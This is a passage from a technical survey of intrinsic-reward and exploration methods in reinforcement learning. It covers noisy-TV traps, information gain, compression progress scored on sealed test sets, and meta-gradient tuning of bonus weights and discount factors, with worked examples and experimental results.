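One set of agents used the same kind of features as ICM, which had ignored white noise in the earlier test. The results probably differed because the agent controlled this television. To recognize the channel-changing action, an inverse model needs features that describe the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates noise that is simply present from noise that an action triggers, and describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

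A similar trap arose unplanned in Montezuma's Revenge. The RND experiments also included an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it through the door. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. In a clear case of displacement, it scored 400 points, far below the 2,497 of the agent with no bonus.

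In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how much noise impairs different bonuses. In half of their 30 × 30 grid, each cell had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent gathered data for a model that predicts the patterns. The table gives the model's average error on the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps.

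| Bonus | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixel patterns | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

A model that predicted "50% white" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. RND's target network gives a fixed output for each image, but a random screen keeps producing new images, so RND failed when it received the patterns. Random movement did well here because the grid had no obstacles. The best practical method subtracts from the prediction error a learned estimate of the error that will remain however long the model trains.

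### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

These results depend on whether a bonus fades once the agent has learned all it can. At a weight of 0.05, a visit-count bonus falls below the 1 − γ threshold for γ = 0.99 after 25 visits to the same spot. Prediction error also fades where outcomes are predictable, but on a random screen it settles at the noise level.

In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) study bonuses based on information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. They prove that these bonuses go to zero as the agent becomes certain. They also point out that a persistent bonus permanently changes the task and may pull the final policy away from the best one. With a fading bonus, the mixed reward gradually turns back into the task reward, so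 an error in the weight does less lasting harm. A designer can also make any bonus fade by lowering its weight over time, but must then guess how long exploration will take.

An agent's performance can also suffer when its curiosity reward fades. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved it to the third. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more curiosity training in the new level, it covered only 97. It had reached an obstacle it could not pass. Because everything before the obstacle had become familiar, the agent received almost no reward, and its policy deteriorated.

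### The alarm

Fading also does not guarantee that the agent explores the right thing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the first step the agent makes a permanent choice:

- In inspection mode, the machine reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
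- In play mode, the machine gives no answer, but its display stays on. A button chooses the displayed digit, and a fair coin chooses its color.

The agent can observe whether the alarm is ringing in both modes. It already knows the rule behind the display, and that rule is the same whether or not the alarm will ring, so the agent can learn nothing from the display.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the records they collect. One policy dominates another if its record is enough to simulate the other's. More exactly, there must be a procedure that turns the first policy's record into one whose statistics match the second's as closely as desired, given enough observation time. The same procedure must work in every possible world. The dominance is strict if the second policy's record is not enough to simulate the first's.

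An inspecting agent can simulate a playing agent's record by tossing coins for the colors and copying the alarm observations. A playing agent cannot do the reverse, because it lacks the initial answer. If its alarm has been silent so far, its record looks the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring after the record ends. Any procedure must therefore answer "it will ring" with the same probability p in both cases. It is wrong with probability p if the alarm never rings and 1 − p if it rings late, so its error probability is at least a half in one of the two cases. Watching for longer does not help, because the alarm could still ring later. Inspecting strictly dominates playing, yet playing is the best policy under each of three common kinds of bonus.

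With a count-based bonus, the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for each observation, where N is the number of times it has already seen that observation's label. There are four labels, and seeing one of them n times earns about 2√n in total. An inspecting agent sees a blank display and a silent alarm almost all the time, and both have the same label, so it earns at most 2√H + 2 over H steps. A playing agent spreads its observations over more labels. If it keeps choosing the higher digit, half its observations are silence and the rest are split evenly between two colors, which earns roughly 3.4√H in a long run. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every run of 64 steps or more, all the best policies skip inspection. The bonus per step fades to zero in both modes, but by then the agent has permanently chosen between them.

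With a **prediction error** reward, the agent earns −log₂ q for an observation to which it had given probability q. The live display's color is a fair coin toss, so each observation of it earns one bit. A blank display earns nothing. Playing earns at least as much as inspecting at every step, so it is best for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Using −q as the reward gives the same result.

**Empowerment.** This reward measures how much influence the agent has over what it will observe. For a sequence of n actions and the observation Y that follows the last of them, it is

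max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the observation, and the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. The agent controls the digit on a live display, which is worth one bit, but it has no influence over a blank display or the alarm. An agent that inspects with probability s averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step, so the best value of s is zero.

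In all three cases, the bonus rewards the wrong thing. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best possible policy exactly, and the agent in the prediction-error case makes ideal forecasts, so more data or a better training algorithm would only make an agent choose the display more reliably. In the television maze, however, some agents reached the goal with more training, so slow learning was at least part of the problem.

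The result applies only to specified versions of the bonuses, not to the learned image models that Bellemare and colleagues used. The alarm problem contains no task reward, so it does not give a weight at which a bonus becomes harmful. The choice of mode is permanent, whereas an agent training on a video game can start again and try the other option.

### Bonuses that reward better exploration

Viteri and colleagues also identify bonuses that avoid this failure. If q is the agent's probability distribution over possible worlds before an observation and p is the distribution afterwards, the information gain is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all worlds. A related reward, the Brier gain, is the sum of (p − q)². Under either reward, the best policy is to inspect the alarm for any discount factor below 1.

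They prove a more general result for the undiscounted total reward. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a positive probability. Then a policy that strictly dominates another has a higher expected total information gain and a higher expected total Brier gain. If some policy can simulate all the others, the policies with the highest expected totals are exactly those that can do so.

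The proof relies on cancellation, as potential-based shaping does. Expected information gain at each step is the expected fall in uncertainty, so the total depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and at the end. Other measures of belief change lack this property, and an agent can earn more from them by learning less. In one example the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. The totals without discounting are:

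| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared change in √probability) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The guarantee for information gain can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds. The alarm has infinitely many because it could ring after any delay, and without discounting every policy earns the same two bits in total. An agent that watches forever becomes almost certain on average, even though it can never rule out a late alarm. The guarantee does extend to some infinite collections of worlds if the starting uncertainty is finite and the collection contains its own limits. The alarm's worlds don't meet the second condition. As the delay grows, they approach a world where inspection indicates that an alarm will come but it never does, and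 that world is not in the collection.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any collection of worlds, but they show that no algorithm can compute it in general. Even the guarantees for information gain assume a complete list of possible worlds and exact updating of beliefs, but an agent that learns from images has to approximate both. Information gain also rewards learning a fact whether or not it is useful for the task, so a designer who adds it to a task reward still has to choose its weight.

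## Compression progress scored on held-out data

Decades earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a reward that needs only a predictive model and a way to score it, not a list of possible worlds. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors. A year later, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), he pointed out that such an agent keeps returning to whatever is random, and rewarded it for improvements in its predictions instead. One network predicted what would happen next, and a second estimated how reliable those predictions were. The curiosity reward was the change in estimated reliability, positive or negative, and he added it to any reward from the task. In a world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

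### Paying for saved bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has done and observed, and looks for a shorter description of it. The description contains a model, such as a rule or a neural network, and a list of corrections for the places where the model's predictions are wrong. Let L(m, h) be the total length in bits when model m describes the history h. When learning replaces an old model with a new one, the intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved:

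r = L(old model, h) − L(new model, h)

Both models must describe the same history. Scoring the old model on a shorter history would penalize the agent for every new observation.

Suppose the history is 1,000 binary digits. The agent's initial model treats them as fair coin tosses, and any other rule takes 20 bits to state.

| Source of the digits | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
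| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 010101…, rule already known | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 010101…, rule newly found | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Coin with 90% heads, bias newly found | 1,000 | 489 | 511 |

Compression progress gives no reward for pure noise or fully known data. Memorizing the fair coin's tosses doesn't help, because a model that contains all 1,000 of them is 1,000 bits long. For the biased coin, a prediction-error bonus would keep giving about 0.47 bits per toss, whereas compression progress gives 511 bits once.

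What counts as noise depends on the compressor. A short program can generate the digits of π, but they look random to a statistical learner, so an agent limited to statistics gets no reward for them. Viteri and colleagues mention an older objection about pseudorandom numbers, which a short program generates from a starting value called a seed. These numbers look like noise until the agent obtains the seed, which lets it compress almost the whole stream at once. The agent then gets a huge reward for learning a fact of little interest.

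Schmidhuber's strongest claim is that this one drive explains curiosity, science, art, music and jokes. He says data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. He calls an unusually large reduction a discovery, such as Newton's law of gravity, which shortened the description of many falling objects. Listeners tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, but they also dislike one so unfamiliar that they can't find any structure in it. The best song to play next therefore has a regularity that the listener doesn't know yet but can learn quickly.

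Schmidhuber's evidence is mostly everyday examples like these, including the grin he saw in the mirror whenever his juggling improved. He also proposed an experiment in which people learn to predict a sequence and rate their enjoyment, to see whether enjoyment peaks when predictions improve fastest. One difficulty is that people happily replay songs they know by heart. Schmidhuber sets aside pleasure that comes from associations, such as the memory of a first kiss, but excluding it makes his claim hard to test on ordinary experience.

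For an agent with a task, compression progress is only a means of doing that task better. Schmidhuber combines external and intrinsic reward through an unspecified function, with a plain sum as his example, so the designer sets the weight. He argues for building in curiosity from the start, because an agent with limited computation and rare external rewards would take too long to discover that curiosity is useful. This argument assumes that explaining the past better helps with future tasks. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, accepts that one can always design an environment where curiosity makes an agent perform worse.

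### Progress on a growing history

Rescoring the whole history after every update takes a lot of computation, so his early systems used only part of it. Even in the ideal version, the rewards need not add up to the difference between the first model and the last, because the history grows between updates and each reward compares two models on a different set of data from the previous reward.

As an extreme case, Viteri and colleagues construct a description language in which the best model is always a copy of the current history. Each new observation makes the copy out of date, and replacing it earns at least one bit of reward, so every policy's total reward is infinite, even in a world with a single unknown bit.

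They also prove that a policy can be optimal for compression progress and never learn that bit. In their example, the agent has two buttons. If it presses one first, it sees the unknown bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if it presses the other first, it sees a fair coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first, whatever the agent does.

The designer fixes the compressor, including any background information it uses, before deciding which button shows the unknown bit. Both buttons give the compressor the same kind of data, a random bit that then repeats forever, so swapping them doesn't change any policy's expected reward. If an optimal policy always starts with the same button, the designer can connect that button to the coin. The policy is still optimal, but it can never do better than guess the unknown bit.

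The theorem shows only that one bad optimum exists under one of the two wirings, and another policy with the same score may press the informative button. A compressor that has information about the wiring in advance might also score the buttons differently. With that knowledge, the information gain is one bit for the informative button and zero for the coin.

### A fixed, hidden test set

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, remove the problem of the growing history by scoring every model on the same test set. The agent can't train on this set, alter it or choose what goes into it. (Goodhart's law, in the title, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it.) Let E(θ) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ, where the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that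 the model gave to the correct answer. The reward for update t is the fall in loss, with its sign:

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

An update that makes the model worse earns a negative reward. Over T updates all the intermediate losses cancel, as in potential-based shaping, which leaves

total reward = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The total reward equals the model's improvement on the test distribution, whatever the agent did along the way. Noise can contribute only a limited amount, because no model's average loss on random data can go below the data's entropy. For example, a model that initially gives a fair coin a 90% probability of heads has an average loss of 1.74 bits per flip. Learning that the coin is fair lowers the loss to 1 bit, so the total reward from the coin is at most 0.74 bits.

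Most agents discount later rewards. The discounted total of the progress bonus is the starting loss minus a weighted average of the later losses, so it is also bounded. This makes the mixing weight λ easier to choose than for a bonus that repeats at every step. If the loss always lies between 0 and 4.6, the cap in Mittal and Gupta's experiments, the weighted bonus totals of any two policies differ by at most 4.6λ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.37, which is more than 4.6λ when λ is below about 0.08. A policy that never reaches the goal then cannot be the best one.

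A real test set has a finite number of examples, n, so the measured loss differs somewhat from the true loss. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model that the agent could reach. At worst, the measured loss of the first model is too high by Δ and that of the last model is too low by Δ, so the measured total exceeds the real improvement by at most 2Δ. The number of updates doesn't matter, because only the first and last models remain in the sum. If the agent can reach N different models and the loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

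Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With R = 4.6, n = 512, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the possible excess 2Δ is about 0.94. Allowing a million models raises it only to 1.20, and using four times as many test examples halves it. In the experiments, the estimation error fell at close to the predicted 1/√n rate. The formula is of little use for a neural network large enough to memorize the test set, because Δ is then no longer small.

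### How the guarantee fails

A designer might replace each negative reward with zero because punishing an agent for forgetting seems harsh. Suppose a model can be in state a, with a loss of 1.0, or state b, with a loss of 1.5, and the agent can move it back and forth between them.

| Move | Signed reward | Reward with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| a to b (forgetting) | −0.5 | 0 |
| b to a (relearning) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
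| 100 full cycles | 0 | 50 |

After 100 cycles, the agent has received a total reward of 50 and its model is as good as before. When Mittal and Gupta ran such cycles, the reward without negative values reached 1.42 on average, while the signed reward was −0.07, which matched the real change. One of Schmidhuber's two designs from 1991 kept the sign, but the other used the absolute size of the expected change in the model's predictions. With an unsigned reward, the agent can also be rewarded for changes that make the model worse.

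When progress is scored on the agent's own data, there is no fixed standard, so the agent can choose material on which it improves easily while getting worse at what the test set measures. In Mittal and Gupta's comparison, total progress was about 29 to 30 on the agent's own data and 0.72 to 0.74 on the hidden set, a difference of about 40 times. When data selection was most biased, performance on the hidden set became slightly worse.

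This weakness affects a recent proposal for a combined reward. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for curious agents with limited resources, subtracts four weighted costs from learning progress:

reward = progress − λ_O × observation − λ_E × energy − λ_C × computation − λ_M × memory

Progress is the drop in prediction loss from one update of the model, measured on the observations that follow it. The model can't have memorized these observations, but the agent's actions helped produce them, and the set changes at every step, so total measured progress can exceed any lasting improvement. The weights matter too, since large enough penalties make doing nothing the best policy. The reward has no separate task term. Csaky instead hypothesizes that learning progress and useful control over the environment rise together across many tasks, and would count better prediction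 without better control as evidence against this.

A hidden test set also stops working if the agent trains on it. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 examples and measured apparent progress of +2.39, but the model had become worse by 1.50 on fresh examples. Schmidhuber's measure discourages memorizing by counting the length of the model. The hidden-set reward doesn't count model length, so it depends on keeping the examples away from the agent.

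Keeping the test examples secret may not be enough if the agent can ask for many scores. It can propose thousands of small changes to a model and keep those that score better, some of which fit only the quirks of those examples. Mittal and Gupta tried this with 200 test examples and 8,000 queries, on a simplified task of predicting a single grid cell. The measured progress exceeded the real progress by 3.24, about twice the permitted excess of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

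Scoring each query on a fresh subsample of the test examples reduced the excess to 1.37. Three other defenses reduced it to zero: rounding the scores, releasing only one score, and using a "ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. But these defenses work by giving the agent less feedback, and a single score at the end is little use for rewarding individual updates. Adding test examples also helped. The attack always succeeded with 800 or fewer and never with 3,200 or more, and on the full-sized task the attack stayed within the limit.

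### Does the reward help an agent learn?

A reward that can't overstate progress may still be a poor guide to what the agent should study next. Mittal and Gupta tested this with puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. The learner could train on examples from 24 kinds of puzzle with a learnable rule and 8 kinds that were pure noise. A scheduling algorithm favored the kinds that had yielded the most reward, and the researchers varied only how that reward was defined. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with accuracy measured on hidden test puzzles.

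| Reward or sampling rule | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable puzzles (best case) | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the hidden set | 0.387 | 22% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 18% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |

Prediction error did worst and spent half its training on noise, as expected from the experiments with noisy televisions. Progress on the hidden set beat prediction error in every run and RND in 17 of 20. It beat uniform sampling by only 0.011, but even avoiding noise perfectly would have gained just 0.015. It also spent nearly as much of its training on noise as uniform sampling did, so avoiding noise probably doesn't explain the whole lead. It had an advantage over the other bonuses, because its feedback came from hidden examples of the puzzles used to judge the final model.

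### Predicting progress before paying for it

An agent can measure compression progress only after using computation to learn, so it needs an estimate beforehand to choose what to study. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that "interesting" should refer to this estimate. A network could learn to make the estimate, as in the 1991 system, but the paper lists three obstacles: the correct estimate changes as the agent learns, each training example for the network may require a whole round of learning, and it is hard to tell which data in a large batch caused an improvement.

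They ask instead whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider the shortest program that can reproduce both a piece of data and what the agent already knows within a given number of computing steps. Allowing more steps sometimes reveals a much shorter program, and each such drop in length is a breakthrough. They prove that the probability of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. Expected progress also depends on prior assumptions about the data. A prior based on algorithmic complexity predicts much more future progress from the same record than one based on length alone. Experiments on three very simple systems that can in principle run any program showed the same trends.

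The result supports a simple rule that an agent should move its effort to another subject when progress on the current one has stalled for a long time. The rule is statistical and will sometimes be wrong. Some data have a short description that only a very long computation can find, and the agent could give up on them too early.

### Who chooses the test set

Mittal and Gupta state that their guarantee does not show that the test set captures everything a designer cares about. Suppose the mug-fetching robot earns reward for compression progress on a hidden set of photographs from all over the building. It could earn a large reward by learning to predict carpets and posters, and that improvement would be real even if the robot never picked up a mug.

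The choice of photographs also sets weights. The loss is an average over the test set, so if 90% of the photographs show one corridor, an improvement there counts nine times as much as an equal improvement everywhere else. Even on well-chosen examples, the loss can fall without the model getting more answers right. When Mittal and Gupta changed only how confident a model was in its answers, its loss changed but its accuracy did not.

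A designer who rewards compression progress on held-out data has to choose the held-out examples as well as the weight λ on the bonus. Held-out scores can show whether the model has improved on those examples, but only the ultimate reward can show whether they were the right examples to choose.

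## Intrinsic rewards learned by gradient from the task outcome

The ultimate reward can also adjust a mixing weight while the agent is still training. Capture the Flag training did this by selecting among thirty agents whose mixing weights changed at random. A meta-gradient, which needs only one agent, is the derivative of the ultimate reward with respect to the mixing weight, taken through the agent's learning step. It therefore shows which way to move the weight.

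### The derivative for one weight

Let θ (theta) be the parameters of the policy, J_U(θ) its expected return in ultimate reward, and J_I(θ) its expected return in intrinsic reward. The gradient ∇J is the list of derivatives of J, one for each parameter. With step size α, one update of the inner loop is

θ′ = θ + α[∇J_U(θ) + λ∇J_I(θ)]

The outer loop scores the new policy on J_U alone. The weight λ affects θ′ only through the last term, so dθ′/dλ is α∇J_I(θ), and the chain rule gives

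dJ_U(θ′)/dλ = α ∇J_U(θ′) · ∇J_I(θ)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The product is positive if the bonus has just pushed the policy in a direction that increases the ultimate reward, and negative if it has pushed the other way. The outer loop then changes λ by this product times its own step size, β.

A choice between two slot machines, A and B, is enough to see it work. The policy picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at θ = 0. The task pays 1 for A and the bonus pays 1 for B, so at θ = 0 the task gradient is 0.25 and the bonus gradient is −0.25. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5,

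θ′ = 0 + 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

At the new policy the task gradient is about 0.249, so

dJ_U(θ′)/dλ = 1 × 0.249 × (−0.25) ≈ −0.062

If β is 1, the weight λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. The two gradients have opposite signs for every θ, so λ eventually becomes negative and the bonus turns into a penalty for choosing B. That is useful here, but a designer who wants to prevent it has to set a lower limit on λ.

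### When the agent never meets the goal

A real agent cannot calculate ∇J_U exactly. It estimates the gradient from experience, typically by averaging

G × ∇log π(a|s)

over its actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and G is the ultimate reward that the agent collected afterwards. If the agent has never met the ultimate reward, G is zero in every sample. The estimated task gradient is then zero, the inner product is zero, and λ stays where it was.

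If the agent in the slot machine example starts at θ = −7 instead, it picks A about once in 1,100 tries. In 91% of batches of 100 tries, it never picks A and so learns nothing about whether the bonus is helping. The true derivative is not zero, and averaging over enough batches would estimate it, but all the information comes from the few batches that include A.

This is a particular problem for exploration bonuses. The mug-fetching robot needs its novelty bonus most before its first successful delivery, when the meta-gradient cannot show whether the bonus's weight is too high or too low. The designer's initial guess at the weight determines whether the robot ever makes a delivery, and the meta-gradient can improve the weight only after the first one.

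### A reward function learned during training

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the same chain rule to a whole reward function. In its method, LIRPG, a neural network gives an intrinsic reward for each observation and action. The policy learns from the task reward plus λ times this intrinsic reward, while the reward network learns from the task reward alone. LIRPG takes its aim from the optimal reward framework but replaces the exhaustive search with gradient steps.

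They first added LIRPG to A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on 15 Atari games. After 50 million steps, the agents with learned rewards outscored plain A2C on all 15 games, by more than 10% on nine. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat agents given a constant bonus for staying alive.

The comparison was somewhat favourable to LIRPG. Zheng and colleagues picked games on which A2C already performed well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement, so the agents probably received the task reward often. They also reported the best results from a search over 24 combinations of settings for LIRPG, while A2C kept its defaults. The search included values from 0.003 to 0.05 for the mixing weight λ, which still had to be chosen by hand. The network can in principle learn the right scale for its rewards, but λ also multiplies the network's gradient and so affects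 how fast it learns.

The second set of tests used five simulated robots, trained with PPO. The researchers made the task reward less frequent by accumulating it and delivering the total every 20 steps. Learned rewards improved performance significantly on four robots and made it worse on the fifth, Ant. Policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as those trained on the mixture of learned and task rewards for three robots, worse for one and better for one. The learned reward evidently captured much of the task, although the task reward reached these policies only through the outer loop, as winning did in Capture the Flag. However, a delay of 20 steps is short, and none of these experiments shows that LIRPG can cope with a task reward that the agent rarely receives.

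LIRPG also uses the same episode twice, first to update the policy and then to evaluate the update. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) warn that this may cause problems in highly random tasks. If an action succeeds by luck, the update makes the action more likely, and the same lucky episode then counts as evidence that the update was good. Their own method evaluates each update on different experience.

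### Learning how far ahead to look

Xu and colleagues used the meta-gradient to adjust the discount factor γ. They explain that the best value might change during training because many algorithms learn faster with a low γ, but too low a value produces a short-sighted policy.

In a small demonstration, each state in a chain had its own γ. Half the states gave a steady reward of 0.1, and the other half gave a random reward that averaged zero. The learned γ was high in the steady states and low in the random ones, which kept the noise out of the agent's predictions.

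The main test covered 57 Atari games. Each score in the table is the median over these games when play starts from positions that humans had reached. A score of 100% means the agent played as well as a human player.

| γ chosen by hand | Agent uses this γ throughout | Agent learns its own γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 233.2% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 267.9% |

Even when agents learned γ, the designer still had to choose a time horizon by setting the discount factor that the outer loop uses to score a policy. Raising that factor from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the result by about 35 percentage points. Tuning a fixed γ also gives much of the benefit, since changing it to 0.995 gave about three-quarters of the gain that learning gave at 0.99. When games began with a random number of idle moves instead, learning γ raised the score at 0.995 only from 257.1% to 275.5%.

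Learning γ also changes the 1 − γ threshold for repeated bonuses. A bonus of 0.008 per step is harmless at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.995 it can keep the agent from finishing its task. A fixed mixing weight can therefore become harmful partway through training.

Changing γ during training caused a further problem, because the agent relies on predictions of future reward, and predictions learned under one γ are wrong under another. The researchers therefore gave the current γ to the agent's network as an input. Without that input, the median score with a learned γ was 183%, which is worse than with γ fixed at 0.995. The same problem could occur when an outer loop changes reward weights, since the old predictions would be for a different sum of rewards.

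### Weights that pay off soon

LIRPG evaluates a reward by its effect on the next policy, as the Atari experiments did with γ. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this the usual practice in methods that learn within a single training run, but also cites work in which several update steps did better.

One step can give the wrong answer. Imagine a robot that picks up a key with probability y and, independently, tries a locked door with probability x. Opening the door pays 1 but requires the key, and picking up the key costs 0.1. The ultimate return is

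J_U = xy − 0.1y

The robot gets a bonus for picking up the key, so J_I = y. It starts at x = y = 0 and follows the exact gradients for x and y, with α = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| | x | y | J_U | dJ_U/dλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one update | 0 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| After two updates | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +1.4 |

After one update, the robot often picks up a key that it never uses. The bonus has only reduced its task reward so far, so the one-step meta-gradient lowers λ. By the second update, the robot has started trying the door, and the derivative through both updates is strongly positive. In this tiny problem, a one-step method would soon correct itself because its next meta-gradient is positive. But if the robot needed a thousand updates to learn about the door, λ could reach zero before then.

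Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this problem and measured it for the learning rate, the step size in ordinary neural-network training. They first used a noisy, bowl-shaped loss function in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with settings chosen to reduce the loss at the next step, compared with 4.25 with settings chosen to reduce the loss at step 250. Optimizing for the next step lowered the learning rate early, which quickly damped the noise in the steep directions but left the steps too small to make progress in the shallow ones.

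The effect was larger in a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. When Wu and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule for results after 100 steps, the training loss at step 20,000 was over a thousand times larger than with a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. In their mathematical analysis, the bias arose only with both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present in neural-network training. These results are for learning rates, so they don't establish how large the bias is for reward weights. But the bias seems especially likely to affect exploration bonuses, because their drawbacks come before their benefits.

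### The cost of looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is to differentiate through more updates. Let u be dθ/dλ, the effect of the weight on the current parameters. Each further update changes it to

u′ = (I + αH)u + α∇J_I(θ)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the mixed return. Every update thus multiplies the earlier effects by I + αH. If the multiplier in some direction is 1.01, an effect grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 updates. If the multiplier is 0.99, the effect shrinks to about 0.00004 of its size. The agent estimates all these quantities from samples, and early errors grow along with everything else, so a long window can give a very noisy meta-gradient.

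Differentiating through many updates can also take a lot of memory. Backpropagation, the usual method, runs backwards from the end, so it needs the parameters from every update. For a policy with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, 1,000 updates take 40 gigabytes. Carrying u forward during training avoids this, but needs one extra list of numbers for each reward weight. Wu and colleagues did this because they had only two settings to learn. A designer with three mixing weights could do the same, but it would be impractical for a reward network with a million parameters. For a handful of weights, variance is probably a harder problem than memory.

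Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead without differentiating through the whole window:

1. Update the policy K times with the current settings.
2. Continue for L − 1 more updates, then take a final step on the ordinary training objective. The resulting policy is the target.
3. Hold the target fixed, and change the settings so that the first K updates end closer to it.

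The derivative passes through only the K updates in the first step. On the 57 Atari games, with K = 1, the method had a median score of about 610%, compared with about 350% for an earlier agent that learned the same settings by ordinary meta-gradient. These settings included discount factors and the weights of several terms in the training objective. About 30% of the improvement came from looking further ahead, roughly 45% from computing the target with RMSProp, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each parameter, and about 25% from the choice of distance measure.

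Flennerhag and colleagues ran a simpler test that is closer to the problem of weighting an exploration bonus. Their agent collected two kinds of item on a grid, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 100,000 steps. The outer loop learned the weight on an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. When the outer objective omitted this bonus, the ordinary meta-gradient failed because the agent became too greedy to explore again after a swap. The meta-gradient succeeded when the outer objective included the bonus at a fixed weight, so the researchers still had to choose a weight for the bonus by hand.

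The bootstrapped method didn't need this, and its final step towards the target used no entropy bonus. Without that step, the learned settings would produce the entire target, which could send the learning off course.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Looking ahead by a few updates is still not enough if the agent must spend several episodes finding something out. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore trained a reward function over many lifetimes, each consisting of hundreds of episodes. Only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. The algorithm has four steps:

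1. Draw a new task and a policy with random parameters.
2. Update the policy N times, using only the intrinsic rewards.
3. Change the reward function by a meta-gradient through those N updates, so that the agent collects more task reward over the rest of its lifetime.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the lifetime ends, then start a new one.

A lifetime can include thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. A separate network, the lifetime value function, therefore predicts how much task reward the agent has yet to collect. The estimated lifetime return from step t is

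rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV

where each r is a task reward and V is the prediction after n steps. The method still ignores a reward's direct influence on the policy after more than N updates. But an episode that ends badly can now count as a success if the agent learned something that will be useful later.

The reward function also has a memory of the whole lifetime, including past episodes and task rewards. It can therefore reward the agent for visiting new rooms until the agent finds what it needs.

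This happened in a set of rooms with an invisible goal, which stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. In effect, the learned reward included a weight on exploration that dropped once the agent found the goal. Agents learned faster with this reward than with a visit-count bonus, which kept drawing them elsewhere after they had found the goal.

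A second test had three objects whose values stayed fixed throughout an agent's lifetime. The value of A was drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. Always taking C yields 0.25 per episode on average, while an agent that knows both values and takes the better of A and C gets about 0.40. Because A averages 0, trying it lowers the expected reward for that episode, but learning its value lets the agent earn more over its lifetime. The learned reward encouraged agents to avoid B, try both A and C early on, and then keep returning to whichever was better.

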